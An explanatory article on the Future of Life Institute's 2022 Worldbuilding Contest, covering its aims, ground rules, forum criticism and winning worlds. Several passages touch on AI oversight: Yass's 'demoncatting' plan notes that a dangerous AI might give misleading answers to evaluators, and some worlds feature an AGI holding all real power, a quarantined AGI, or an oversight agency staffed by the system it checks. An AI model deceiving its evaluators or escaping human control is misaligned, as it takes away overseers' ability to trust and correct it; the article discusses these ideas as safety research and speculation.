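# Anna Yelizarova and the Future of Life Institute's 2022 Worldbuilding Contest

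## Anna Yelizarova and the case for describing good futures with AGI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to steer powerful technologies towards beneficial uses and reduce their large-scale risks. Its main concern is artificial intelligence. Five people, including the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, founded it in 2014. In 2022 FLI held a Worldbuilding Contest. Entrants had to describe a plausible world in 2045 where people would want to live and where artificial general intelligence (AGI) had existed for at least five years. Anna Yelizarova managed the contest, which drew 144 entries, according to *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

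Yelizarova has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Stanford University and a master's in communication. She did her graduate research at the Virtual Human Interaction Lab, which studies how people behave in immersive simulations. Before the contest, she had helped program and model virtual worlds for the lab's studies, according to an early staff biography, the Future of Life Institute's *Anna Yelizarova*. The Foresight Institute, another non-profit, lists AI safety, AI governance, global coordination and computational social science among her interests in its profile, *Anna Yelizarova*. She ran several projects at once at FLI. A later version of the FLI biography gives her title as Special Projects Lead and her main project as the Windfall Trust, a plan for sharing the profits of AI.

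Yelizarova defined AGI for contest entrants as AI that is at least as good as a human at every task. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with what people intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example of failed alignment is a factory AI that turns all the world's matter into paperclips because its objective was to make them.

Worldbuilding is the construction of a detailed, internally consistent fictional world, including its history, politics and technology. Aguirre's example was Star Wars, whose many planets, ships and governments fit a set of rules. Faster-than-light travel is easy, for instance, and AI is apparently hard, since the robots only reach human level. A viewer who knows the rules would be surprised to see something from Star Trek. FLI took this technique from novelists and film studios and applied it to the next two decades of the real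 world.

### The argument on the podcast

Aguirre and Yelizarova made their case at length in *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast released on 9 February 2022. They wanted the contest for somewhat different reasons.

Aguirre compared societies to people who set long-term goals for their careers and families. Life rarely follows the plan, but these people end up somewhere different from where drifting would have taken them. He argued that societies could set goals too, but lately have mostly let technology and capitalism determine their direction. He proposed describing a 2045 that people would want, working backwards to what would have to happen in between, and looking for the parts that someone could start on now. He did not expect events to follow the plan, and claimed only that a society with a goal will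 probably get closer to it than a society without one.

He did not object to dystopias. He said a parent protects a child by imagining every accident, but will miss opportunities and weigh the risks badly if accidents are all the parent imagines.

Aguirre also argued that people who think about the future in the abstract tend to say only that it will contain some technology. Putting a character into a self-driving car raises questions that they would otherwise miss, such as who owns the car, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car spies on the passenger or is private inside. He thought that starting from a fixed date two decades away also helps, because people who start from the present mostly imagine the present with small changes.

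Yelizarova mainly argued that a hopeful world is harder to write than a dystopia, because a detailed hopeful world has to include answers to some of the most pressing problems of the time. The two examples she gave IEEE Spectrum were how governments could deploy AGI together instead of racing each other to it, and how to build AGI whose goals match those of humans. A dystopia can leave both problems unsolved and draw its plot from the failure. She hoped some of the answers would be good enough to become "actual policy efforts we can pursue in the real world".

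This is a good reason to set the exercise but a weaker reason to trust the results. An author can invent a treaty and simply write that every government kept it. Entrants face the difficulty Yelizarova described only if they make themselves explain why the treaty worked, or if judges require it.

She also wanted many kinds of people to enter, from policy researchers to digital artists, because even agreeing on a desirable future is "a huge, huge challenge". She said FLI was not pushing any particular future and was mostly collecting suggestions. This is slightly at odds with Aguirre's argument that a society steers by a goal, because a collection of incompatible worlds doesn't provide one. The two positions are compatible if the contest gathers candidates and leaves the choice to a later, much larger conversation, which seems to be what both meant. FLI's neutrality was also limited, since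 its ground rules had already fixed a good deal about 2045.

Her last argument was that people with a better relationship to the future would be readier to work for it. She said that films and books have "bombarded" people with dystopia, and she believed that this shapes how a society sees its future. She added that she did not want a naive vision of the future in which everything turns out fine. In May, she told IEEE Spectrum that the dystopian images made her wonder "what kind of effect that has on our worldview as a society".

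It was safer to put this as a question, since neither speaker on the podcast cited a study of whether hopeful visions make people act, though researchers could test it. The public picture of AI is also not uniformly dark. Salon (2023) described utopian visions as central to the hype around AGI, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman on colonising space and curing all diseases. Yelizarova avoided that kind of promise. "We're not trying to push utopia," she told IEEE Spectrum; the aim was to show futures that were not dystopian, "so people have something to work toward".

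### FLI's four aims

FLI also put its reasons in writing. In a January 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers already worry about AI risk, the Future of Life Institute explained that reducing risk is only half of its mission. The other half is to promote uses of technology that benefit all life on Earth, and the contest came largely out of that half. FLI listed four goals:

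1. to encourage people to think about the future in more positive terms;
2. to find ideas for its policy work and for projects it might run or fund;
3. to meet collaborators from outside its existing network;
4. to improve its messaging.

The second and third goals are modest, and FLI could check them against its own records. Each entry would amount to a roadmap from 2022 to 2045, and its account of how the world avoided an AI arms race, for example, might suggest a policy worth investigating. FLI also wanted more artists and writers as collaborators, since it had few in its network. The first goal is much more ambitious. FLI said it was still debating how to reach enough people to shift attitudes, perhaps through screenwriters and film-makers or by placing the short stories in major outlets. It did not propose a way to measure whether attitudes had changed.

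The fourth goal rests on an argument about how to communicate risk. FLI reasoned that a vivid picture of a disaster makes it easy to imagine, so people react to the fact that it could happen and lose sight of how likely it is, and some turn against the technology altogether. Communicators usually pair warnings with other messages to counter this, but FLI argued that one common message, that much can be done to lower the risk, gives people no reason to accept any risk at all. For that, they need to hear what they stand to gain. FLI had little to offer them because so few people had worked out what a good future with AGI might consist of, and the winning worlds were meant to provide examples.

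The step about solutions seems logically right to me, because even a smaller risk isn't worth taking for nothing. But the premise about vividness applies to good futures too. If a vivid catastrophe makes people forget about probability, a vivid paradise should do the same, and an audience that has met a charming family in 2045 may overestimate the chance of getting there. FLI did not address this. It also assumed that opposition to the technology would be an unwelcome side effect of its warnings. In 2024, FLI asked for material about the risks in its next big creative contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*.

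### The 2019 summit and the loyal assistant

FLI claimed in the forum post that several of its policy initiatives had begun at an earlier worldbuilding event, the Augmented Intelligence Summit of March 2019. Aguirre described one idea from the summit in detail on the podcast.

The summit lasted four days at a retreat centre in Scotts Valley, California. Aguirre organised it with Gaia Dempsey, founder of the consultancy 7th Future, and two others. He recalled 40 to 50 participants. On the event's page, the Future of Life Institute's *Augmented Intelligence Summit*, the organisers presented it as an experiment to test the hypothesis that a mixed group could develop a concrete and realistic vision of a good future with AI, and that the vision could inform policy, industry and research.

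In the schedule Gronlund (2019) published in *AIS Program*, groups of five to seven people began by inventing a character and imagining that character's day in 2045. The next day each group took one field, such as healthcare or economic justice, and worked out what systems that world would need. Red teams then attacked the world and blue teams defended it. On the third day participants pursued goals inside the world, as in a role-playing game, and began designing real projects to present on the last morning.

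Aguirre said the idea of the fiduciary AI assistant came out of this. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, has a legal duty to act in a client's interest. Today's AI systems do not always have such a duty, and a shopping assistant may quietly favour the company that built it. A fiduciary assistant would work only for its user. Aguirre said the idea had led to "two published papers" and some planned initiatives, and that he and his colleagues might not have thought along those lines without the exercise.

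Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, call a system loyal to the degree that it minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible and puts the user's interests first. They argue that disclosure isn't enough, because companies would bury the notices in terms of use or show so many that users dismiss them. They focus instead on the business model. If a company earns money from what the assistant does, such as which product it recommends, its financial interests will conflict with the user's. If the company earns money because people use the assistant, through a subscription or the price of a phone, that conflict goes away.

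They also consider an objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his example, a user has accidentally booked dinner with both his wife, for their twentieth anniversary, and a visiting secretary-general, and his perfectly loyal assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They answer that a loyal assistant should reflect the user's own values, including his regard for other people, but should also give others some minimum weight and observe some hard ethical limits. They concede that this does nothing about users who mean harm.

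Aguirre and colleagues published that paper in *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*. The same four people wrote the sequel, *AI Loyalty by Design* (Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, 2021), for an Oxford handbook. They argue that designers should build loyalty into AI systems from the start wherever a high degree of it is appropriate, and that governments could require it in some contexts.

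The idea's history is more complicated than Aguirre's account of it, because fiduciary AI assistants already appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019), a description of the summit's fictional world that participants received a week beforehand. The document defines them as assistants that must act for their owners. If an owner proposes an obvious crime, the assistant will refuse and dissuade the owner but not report them. The document also includes a timeline in which a company markets the concept in 2029 and the EU and US adopt standards in 2032. So the participants did not come up with the idea during the exercises. The organisers may have thought of it while drafting Earth 2045, which would still be worldbuilding, or they may have already had it. The summit ran under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, so outsiders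 cannot trace how the discussions changed the idea.

Part of it was older still. In the 2020 paper, Aguirre and colleagues present loyal assistants as building on a proposal to regulate technology companies as "information fiduciaries". They cite a 2016 article by the legal scholar Jack Balkin but do not mention the summit.

The idea has lasted. Aguirre (2024) still presented it to a Colorado audience five years after the summit, and Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, applies fiduciary design to conversational agents. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents, starting in fields such as healthcare and finance. They put the duty on the companies because software has no legal personhood and no assets to pay a judgment. Like Aguirre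 and Dempsey's group, they think disclosure is not enough. But they cite neither of that group's papers and argue from the ordinary law of agency, so people can evidently reach this idea without worldbuilding.

This leaves one case in which people who were building a fictional world developed a good idea and published it. It shows that the two activities can go together, but not how often, because FLI did not report how many of the summit's other ideas came to nothing. There is also no comparison with four days of ordinary discussion among the same people. The case is also better evidence about organisers than about entrants. Aguirre and Dempsey set up the summit and then wrote both papers with two academic colleagues, so FLI never had to take up a stranger's idea. The contest depended on FLI taking up ideas from teams around the world, most of whom it had never met.

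## How the contest worked and the objections to its ground rules

Every entry had to accept seven facts about 2045, which FLI called the ground rules. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* (2022), the forum post that also gave FLI's four aims, lists them. In paraphrase:

1. It is 2045.
2. AGI has existed for five years or more.
3. Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming the world one sector at a time.
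4. The US, the EU and China have kept a stable but uneasy balance of power.
5. India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
6. There are still problems, but there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
7. The world isn't a dystopia, and its prospects look good.

Yelizarova and Aguirre explained the ground rules on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Yelizarova wanted a date that most people could expect to live to see, because a writer can reinvent almost everything about a very distant world. The contest included AGI because AI is FLI's main concern. The rule about sectors allowed people from any field to enter by working out how AI would affect their own field.

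Aguirre said the political rules kept the rest of the world as close to the present as possible because FLI wanted AI to be the one large change. Entrants could not include a world government, a million small powers, a "COVID 20" that killed half of humanity, or a nuclear war between the US and Russia. On the rule against dystopias, he said that fictional dystopias usually begin as somebody's attempt at utopia, and that it was "almost liberating" to imagine a good world without irony.

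He also admitted that the rules were in tension. AGI would let machines do most jobs, including intellectual ones, yet the world of 2045 had to be recognisable. He left entrants to resolve this by describing the events and institutions that had kept AGI under control. FLI added a similar explanation to its forum post on 21 January 2022, saying that the rules were meant to make people work out exactly how the world might avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets of power as AGI arrives.

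FLI required each world to be plausible but not necessarily the most probable, stressing that worldbuilding is not prediction. Much of the later argument was about whether any world could follow the rules and still be plausible.

### What a team had to submit

An entry had four parts. The first was a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one data point, such as a rise in GDP, for every year. A complete timeline had at least 72 items. FLI would disqualify a timeline that covered fewer than ten years. The second part was two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045.

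The third part was a set of 14 questions, most with a 250-word limit on the answer. One was "How has your world avoided major AI/AGI arms races and wars?" Another was whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest or many were about equal. The last was "What's been a notable trend in the way that people are finding fulfilment?"

Several questions required details that a utopian writer would rather leave vague. Entrants had to state whether wealth was distributed more or less equally than in 2022, and by how much. They had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%. They also had to name the human rights that were less respected than in 2022, in the US and in another country of their choice. The human rights question is well designed because it makes an optimist look for what has become worse.

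The fourth part was an original piece of art, video, music or other non-text media, at most five minutes long. Some forum readers disliked this requirement because they could write but not draw. One planned to try prompts in an AI image generator until it produced something decent. Another suggested that FLI hire an artist for the worlds it published.

FLI wanted the parts to fit together, with the stories featuring institutions and technologies from the answers. To some extent, this made entrants explain their ideas, since an invented treaty needed a year on the timeline and a role in the answer about arms races.

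### Calendar, turnout and prizes

The contest opened on 1 January 2022 and closed on 15 April. The judges then had a month to choose 20 finalists. FLI planned to publish the finalists' worlds on 15 May and let the public comment and vote for a month. The judges would use this feedback to rank the finalists, and FLI would announce the winners on 15 June. Jackson Wagner, a finalist with no connection to FLI, encouraged forum readers to take part in a 6 June post titled *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. He gave the date for the winners as "late June" rather than 15 June.

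The 144 teams included 352 people from 44 countries, according to *Worldbuilding competition*, the Future of Life Institute's summary page from after the contest. That is an average of about 2.4 people per team, so many entrants must have worked alone or in pairs.

FLI advertised $100,000 in prizes, but the listed prizes come to less than that:

| Prize | Number | Each | Total | Total if every winner is a team of five |
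| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Judges' extras | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| All | | | $70,000 | $140,000 |

Without the judges' extras, the total is $60,000. The difference comes from a bonus for teams. Aguirre explained that FLI wanted people to work together and that splitting a fixed prize would discourage them, so larger teams would win larger prizes. A team of five would get double, making its first prize $40,000, or $8,000 each. The maximum of $140,000 assumes that the doubling also applied to the judges' extras.

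The bonus only partly made up for splitting the prize. Someone who cared only about the money and had some chance of winning alone would join a team of five only if that made winning at least two and a half times as likely.

### Could the world stay familiar for five years after AGI?

The forum post drew dozens of comments, and many critics thought the rules described an impossible world. Their objection depends on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff think it will last weeks or months. Many of them also expect it to end in a singularity, a change so rapid and complete that nobody can usefully foresee life after it.

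One commenter strongly expected superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a couple of years of AGI, along with a singularity. If that happened, no story that followed the rules could be plausible. Other commenters doubted that the balance of power would survive AGI even without a singularity.

Aguirre replied that FLI had wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". It had kept the rest of the world similar in the spirit of "varying one thing at a time", and did not claim this was the most likely outcome. He added that a fast takeoff was not guaranteed. At the time, Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, gave about a 20% chance that takeoff would last more than 60 months.

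This shows that the scenario was possible, but only weakly supports its plausibility. The same forecast gave an 80% chance that takeoff would be over within five years, so the rules had picked a scenario with a one-in-five chance before anyone considered the politics.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a more precise answer using an influential definition of slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. An eight-year doubling means growth of about 9% a year. Shah supposed that growth reached that rate halfway through the eight years, and that "AGI" meant the AI of that time. The remaining four years and the two-year doubling would add up to six years. The singularity would come later still, after the economy had started to double in six months, so AGI could exist for more than six years before it.

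The arithmetic is right, but only by a small margin. A two-year doubling means growth of about 41% a year. If it begins as soon as the slow doubling ends, the world economy would already be growing faster than it ever has by the fifth year after AGI. The result also depends on applying the term AGI fairly early. Yelizarova's definition was more demanding, and AI that met it might push growth well past 9%.

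The fiercest critic was a forum user called Czynski, whose side of the exchange is in *All of Czynski's Comments + Replies*. Czynski thought that even Shah's scenario would seriously disrupt geopolitics, and that it was implausible anyway because of recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI could improve its own design and so become better at improving itself. Czynski expected this to take months at most and probably weeks, and wrote that the rules required "no takeoff at all". Shah thought Czynski was either very confident in a fast takeoff or using the term differently from everyone else.

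Czynski also complained that the rules assumed the views of the economist Robin Hanson, who expects AI to advance in small steps, with many comparable AGIs existing at once. Czynski considered this unrealistic, arguing that most major advances had come from one company, DeepMind. That claim was already doubtful in January 2022, since GPT-3 had come from OpenAI.

Other people looked for ways to satisfy the rules even if takeoff is fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, offered one. The AGI already has mature technology, but humans have asked it to release inventions slowly so that the shock is bearable. It holds all the real power, and it delegates decisions to the US, the EU and China because humans still want those institutions to matter. He asked whether FLI would accept this. Wagner could not speak for FLI but thought it was exactly the kind of work the contest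 wanted, and listed some more routes:

- AI might stall near human level, though Wagner thought it very unlikely to stop at such a convenient point.
- Governments might cooperate to limit the pace of progress.
- "Some kind of cabal of secret geniuses" at DeepMind might run things from behind the scenes.
- The world might be heading for an AI catastrophe in 2050 that nobody has noticed by 2045. Wagner considered this quite likely, but against the spirit of the contest.

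These replies show that some scenarios could satisfy the rules, though only a narrow range. But Kokotajlo's version obeys the rule about the great powers in name only. If the AGI holds all the real power, a clever treaty between Washington and Beijing is irrelevant, and FLI was hoping to learn from that sort of treaty.

At least one entrant thought the rules made AI advance too fast. On *Imagine a World*, the Future of Life Institute's later podcast about the entries, a speaker expects AGI to progress "much more slowly" than in their own story, and found it extremely contrived that people could handle AI well even at the story's speed.

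### Kokotajlo and "easy mode"

Kokotajlo was "totally on board" with asking for good futures, but he worried about how writers would get to them. How well things go depends partly on facts that nobody can do much about, such as the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. A writer who needs a happy ending will assume the most favorable version of these facts. The stories would then be unrealistic in ways that have nothing to do with anyone's choices, and people who used them as targets would fail.

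He compared the contest to asking writers in January 2020 for optimistic stories about the coming COVID pandemic, with few deaths and little economic disruption. The writers would have made the virus less infectious and less deadly, the masks and vaccines more effective, and the public more obedient. Governments that planned from these stories might have chosen lockdowns harsh enough to do a lot of damage but too mild to control the virus.

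He proposed that FLI tell contestants to start from a realistic future and then describe actions that steer it somewhere good. The actions could be extremely difficult, since people can still aim for them. He wanted judges to treat setting the background facts to "easy mode" as cheating and to mark it down harshly. He thought it even more important to warn anyone who planned to learn from the winning worlds.

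Aguirre agreed with the principle. He wrote that the interesting cases are those where things go well "due to agency rather than luck", and that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would consider adjusting the rules a bit. FLI's later page has the same seven rules, and its list of requirements does not mention the problem.

This was the most useful criticism in the thread, because it applies even if the rules are perfectly plausible, and acting on it would have taken little effort. But FLI could not have adopted the whole fix, because it had already set one of Kokotajlo's background facts by requiring a recognisable world five years after AGI. Entrants who expected a fast takeoff could not start from a future they found realistic, and had to find some reason why AGI had not transformed the world by then.

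### Was a familiar future a lie?

Czynski also objected to showing people this kind of future at all. The argument starts from *Eutopia is Scary*, an essay in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early 21st century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but it would still amaze, disgust and frighten him. Czynski inferred that a truly good future must frighten us too, and that a future which looks normal is less realistic than either a utopia or a dystopia. Because the contest rules required every world to look normal, Czynski argued that using these worlds in FLI's messaging would be lying to the public, and that FLI might end up believing the lie and setting its priorities by it. Czynski encouraged entrants to break the rules.

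Wagner replied that the contest was about 2045, not the final state of civilisation, and that people who had solved alignment would probably ask their AGI to lead them into the stranger parts of the future slowly. He also argued that if a future is really good, there must be some honest way to convey that. Nobody can imagine infinity, he said, but comparing it to the stars in the night sky is better than comparing it to the apples in a bucket. Czynski answered that nothing guarantees a description that is both appealing and honest.

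They also disagreed about whether an AGI could change the world slowly. In Wagner's example, the owner of an aligned superintelligence asks it for 15% growth a year for 30 years and no big wars. Czynski thought that such growth would obviously change world politics, and that a second, less restrained AGI would soon upset everything. Robert Kralisch, another commenter, thought the first AGI could quietly prevent a second. At 15% a year the economy doubles in five years, which a familiar political order might survive, but after 30 years it is about 66 times as large, and it is hard to believe that politics would still look the same.

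Wagner's main defence was that people may describe an unlikely goal. He mostly expected AGI to end in disaster, but if the chance of any good outcome were 30%, he saw nothing wrong with writing about the 30%. He thought a story with a 0.001% chance would be different, because readers might think it more likely than it is. But he argued that a specific, improbable story can also work as a plan, like that of a rocket start-up that intends to support itself with NASA cargo contracts, launch a satellite internet business and use the profits to colonise Mars. He thought FLI had chosen a goal that nearly everyone could accept and left entrants to find a plausible way there. Aguirre agreed with most of this and added that FLI saw the contest as the first step in a bigger programme with other sets of constraints.

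Wagner conceded that if the most plausible path to a good 2045 was one FLI would not want to publish, such as his secret cabal scenario, entrants would write about respectable paths that probably wouldn't work.

Czynski's accusation is too strong for the contest itself, since FLI told everyone that the worlds were speculative. It is fairer as a warning about FLI's plan to use the worlds in its messaging. Someone who reads one of the short stories in a magazine will not have read the ground rules, and may not realise that FLI had decided on the peace and the familiar politics in advance.

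### The rules and the forecasts of late 2026

The rules required AGI by 2040 at the latest, and some forecasters now expect it much sooner. Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. That would strengthen the commenters' complaint, because the great powers would have to stay in balance for about fifteen years after AGI instead of the minimum of five. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, the latest date the rules allowed for AGI. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The pace of change after AGI is just as disputed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing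 quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. If they are right, AI could well transform the world one sector at a time, as FLI's third rule assumed.

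## The winning and finalist worlds

Mako Yass of Auckland, New Zealand, won the contest with a world called *To Light*. FLI announced the result on 1 July in Jones (2022), *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*. Yass, who has a background in programming and analytic philosophy, entered alone. According to the published prize list, he won $20,000, without the team bonus.

The second prizes are harder to establish. FLI had planned two, but its podcast notes describe three worlds as second-place entries: *Core Central*, *Peace Through Prophecy* and *Crossing Points*. *Crossing Points* is the doubtful one, because the host of FLI's episode about it introduces it as a third-place winner. The headings in Jones's newsletter skip from 2nd place to 4th, probably because only two worlds tied for second. After a three-way tie, the next rank would be 5th. So *Crossing Points* almost certainly won a third prize,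 along with *Digital Nations*, *Hall of Mirrors*, *Computing Counsel* and one other world. That gives one first prize, two seconds and five thirds, as FLI had planned.

Jackson Wagner, whose team made *Peace Through Prophecy*, had picked four favourites among the 20 finalists more than three weeks earlier. Wagner recommended *Core Central* to people who wanted something like a UN report and *To Light* to people who didn't. The other two picks were *Hall of Mirrors* and the team's own entry. The four won the first prize, both second prizes and a third prize.

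### Life in *To Light*

Yass told the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine a World* podcast that he entered mainly because he had seen people say the contest's requirements were impossible to meet. "They had a really good point, but there were holes in it," he said, and he thought he could get through them.

His 2045 is still very strange. An AI-designed pill called Brightmoss prevents most diseases and greatly extends life. It is partly alive and keeps working as an organism inside the body, and dove-shaped drones hand it out free. People who want to go further can undergo "tempering", which moves a mind into a tougher and more flexible medium. Yass had no particular process in mind, because he doubted anyone could know the details this early. Some people have moved to enormous structures around the sun, built to minimize the delay in conversations between their inhabitants.

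Every person also owns an equal share of humanity's future resources. Yass hoped that excellent financial advice for everyone would then keep wealth roughly equal without further redistribution, but he said it was unclear whether this would work.

The main remaining problem is that some people refuse the pill and die. One of the two short stories involves a retreat community that has given up screens, whose members believe a false rumour linking Brightmoss to a flesh-eating fungus. Nobody forces them to take the pill. Yass thinks a good future has to leave room for them, but he regards each death as a tragedy, so the rest of society keeps trying to persuade them. He was unsure about building the drama around this conflict because he imagined that very few people lived that way but had never made this clear.

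A single aligned AGI makes all of this possible. Yass explains in an appendix to the entry, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the AGI spreads over the world and takes in the wishes of every human so thoroughly that it stops being a separate agent. People call what remains Peace. Kokotajlo had asked FLI about a similar scenario, in which the AGI holds all the real power. Yass answers that an AI with human interests at heart "hands the control right back".

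### Yass's safety plan

Yass expects that developers who keep training more powerful systems will one day suddenly get one that makes its own decisions and pursues its own strategy. He also expects them to get its goals wrong, because people get most things wrong the first time, and they may not have a second chance. Governments had heard such arguments in the abstract and done little, so Yass wanted to confront them with direct evidence that a particular AI was dangerous before anyone released it.

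He called the method Demonstration of Cataclysmic Trajectory, or "demoncatting". It has four steps:

1. Researchers learn to read the AI's internal knowledge. They search it for patterns of facts that any capable system would have to know. In Yass's toy example they find unknown symbols related in a certain way: A is B, C is also B, and A is above C. As they trace more relations, only one reading still fits, in which A is the sky, B is blue and C is the ocean.
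2. They find the process by which the AI looks up its own knowledge, and use it to put in questions of their own.
3. They ask what the AI expects to happen if they release it. For example, if it had free and unmonitored internet access, would anything like humans still be walking around in an Earth-like environment a hundred years from now?
4. They show any alarming answers to world leaders. The leaders agree to a worldwide moratorium on unjustifiably risky work and set up a joint international project to solve alignment.

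Researchers could prepare and partly automate the first three steps in advance. If they did, very little time would pass between the first AGI and the warning.

The first step makes the large assumption that an AI's knowledge would be legible enough. Yass did not know whether it would be, and pointed out that matching one enormous web of relations against another is a hard computing problem. He thought AI should at least be easier to read than a brain, since researchers can copy and search software as they like. On the podcast he said that in practice demoncatting would probably be the same project as existing research into how machine learning systems work internally.

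Yass also says the method is "not a reliable test for alignment". His entry had accidentally implied that it was, and FLI let him correct it. A dangerous system might give misleading answers. A safe system could also seem dangerous, because an alarming answer may describe something people would welcome. An AI that expects there to be no biological humans in a thousand years may be planning to kill them, or it may expect them to have chosen another form. Yass found it surprisingly difficult to write a precise question that distinguishes these two cases.

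He argued that the plan could still succeed despite this, because it only has to work some of the time. One clear case of an AI predicting that its release would end in human extinction might be enough to frighten governments into acting. This argument is reasonable as long as everyone treats the method only as an alarm. But a company might treat a reassuring answer as permission to release its system, even though, by Yass's own account, such an answer proves very little.

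The fourth step depends on politics. In the story, AI companies first coordinate, and then governments join an alliance called the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence. Every advanced AI research institution must belong to it. When the podcast's host asked what would make researchers look for bad news about their own systems, Yass said that none of them wants a misaligned AI to kill them. He conceded that this doesn't always affect what an organisation decides, and suggested vast public funding for alignment teams inside every AI research organisation.

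He chose "cataclysmic" over "catastrophic" for the name because some enormous changes would be good, and he feared that frightened leaders might ban all such changes forever. He considered that outcome an existential catastrophe in itself.

### Wagner's route through better government

Theodore, a later commenter on the appendix, found it absurd that a world about living indefinitely had won when humanity can't support its current lifespans, and called for direct democracy and a new economic system. Yass replied that most people should probably keep working on civic and economic reform, but that a future in which such reforms decided history "would not have been honest".

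In *Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, governments improve before they have to handle AGI. Wagner (2022) gives the reason in *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, arguing that today's governments are too slow and clumsy for the task and citing their response to COVID as evidence.

It relies mainly on prediction markets and liquid democracy. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens, so a contract's price is an estimate of the event's probability. In a liquid democracy, citizens can vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust, and take it back at any time. By 2045 the US Congress no longer passes most laws directly. Instead, it debates a weighted index of things like life expectancy, social trust and GDP, and traders bet on whether each proposed law would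 raise or lower the index. Laws with a good forecast pass automatically if they respect rights and are easy to understand. Robin Hanson proposed this system under the name futarchy.

The reforms begin by accident in 2024, when China encourages local governments to automate their paperwork with AI and some provinces go further, trying AI economic models and prediction markets. Those provinces prosper, and rivals at home and abroad copy them to get the same growth. Each reform also makes the next one easier.

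In 2038, AI nearly causes a war between the US and China. Military AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive deployments, which lead the other side's systems to do the same. For about a day, each country believes the other is invading. Diplomats defuse the crisis, and in 2040 the major powers sign the Delhi Accords, which merge the top AI laboratories into one Alignment Project, put chip factories and supercomputers under national control, and cap inequality and the pace of economic growth. The superpowers accept these terms partly because the far future will be so strange that nobody can say who would win it.

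The accords are the most detailed answer among these worlds to Yelizarova's question about how governments could avoid racing each other to AGI. Futarchy is more doubtful. One commenter pointed Wagner to a 2021 critique by Vaintrob, who concluded that effective altruists should not spend resources promoting it.

### One AGI or a thousand

Seven Cambridge academics wrote *Core Central*. Henry Shevlin and Beba Cibralic came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Lara Mani, Clarissa Rios Rojas, Jessica Bland and Catherine Richards from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). John Burden worked at both. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), which calls the entry *Meraki*, describes a central system that runs on a supercomputer under an unclaimed part of Antarctica and directs other "Cores" for continents, regions and fields such as health. The Cores work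 largely on their own because messages take too long to cross the world. Burden based this arrangement on the octopus, which has much of its brain in its arms. Most people deal only with Avatars, friendly embodied AIs that work as teachers, doctors and diplomats.

Burden defended the single system on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. He thought that two AGIs with slightly different values could come into conflict even if both meant well, with humanity caught between them. He also admitted that so much centralisation could lead to totalitarianism. The team's safeguard is a UN agency whose officers, some human and some Avatars, make sure that the central system considers many cultures' values. But an AI created this agency, and some of its staff are parts of the system they are supposed to check. Countries have joined the Cores one after another because joining benefits them. The timeline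 ends just before they vote on merging into one state, so the team barely stayed within Aguirre's ban on world governments.

Rebecca Rapple's finalist world also has one AGI, called TAI, but no agency to check it. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* describes how TAI connects to nearly every human brain through an implanted or worn interface and issues a currency called Contribucks, which people earn by doing good for others and which loses value if saved. Humans don't directly control TAI, but they trust it because they think it helps them live better lives and because it has told them it "loves every soul". Yass's plan assumes the opposite, that an AI's friendly statements are no evidence of what it will do.

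Michael Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, created *Hall of Mirrors* with Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith. In their world, DeepMind keeps the one AGI, Siren, in quarantine and lets it produce only music and a few books on carefully chosen subjects. The company screens the people who hear the music and follows up with them afterwards. Vassar told the Future of Life Institute that giving Siren any more influence would end the world almost immediately.

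Narrower AI systems have changed everything else. They could replace every office worker, but office politics keeps most of these workers employed, and AI therapists help them recover from it. People live in separate media bubbles and no longer agree on what is real. Vassar estimates that hundreds of millions are stuck in pornographic virtual worlds under a kind of AI mind control. Food, travel and medicine are good and cheap, and drug deaths have fallen steeply. This world barely satisfies FLI's rule against dystopias.

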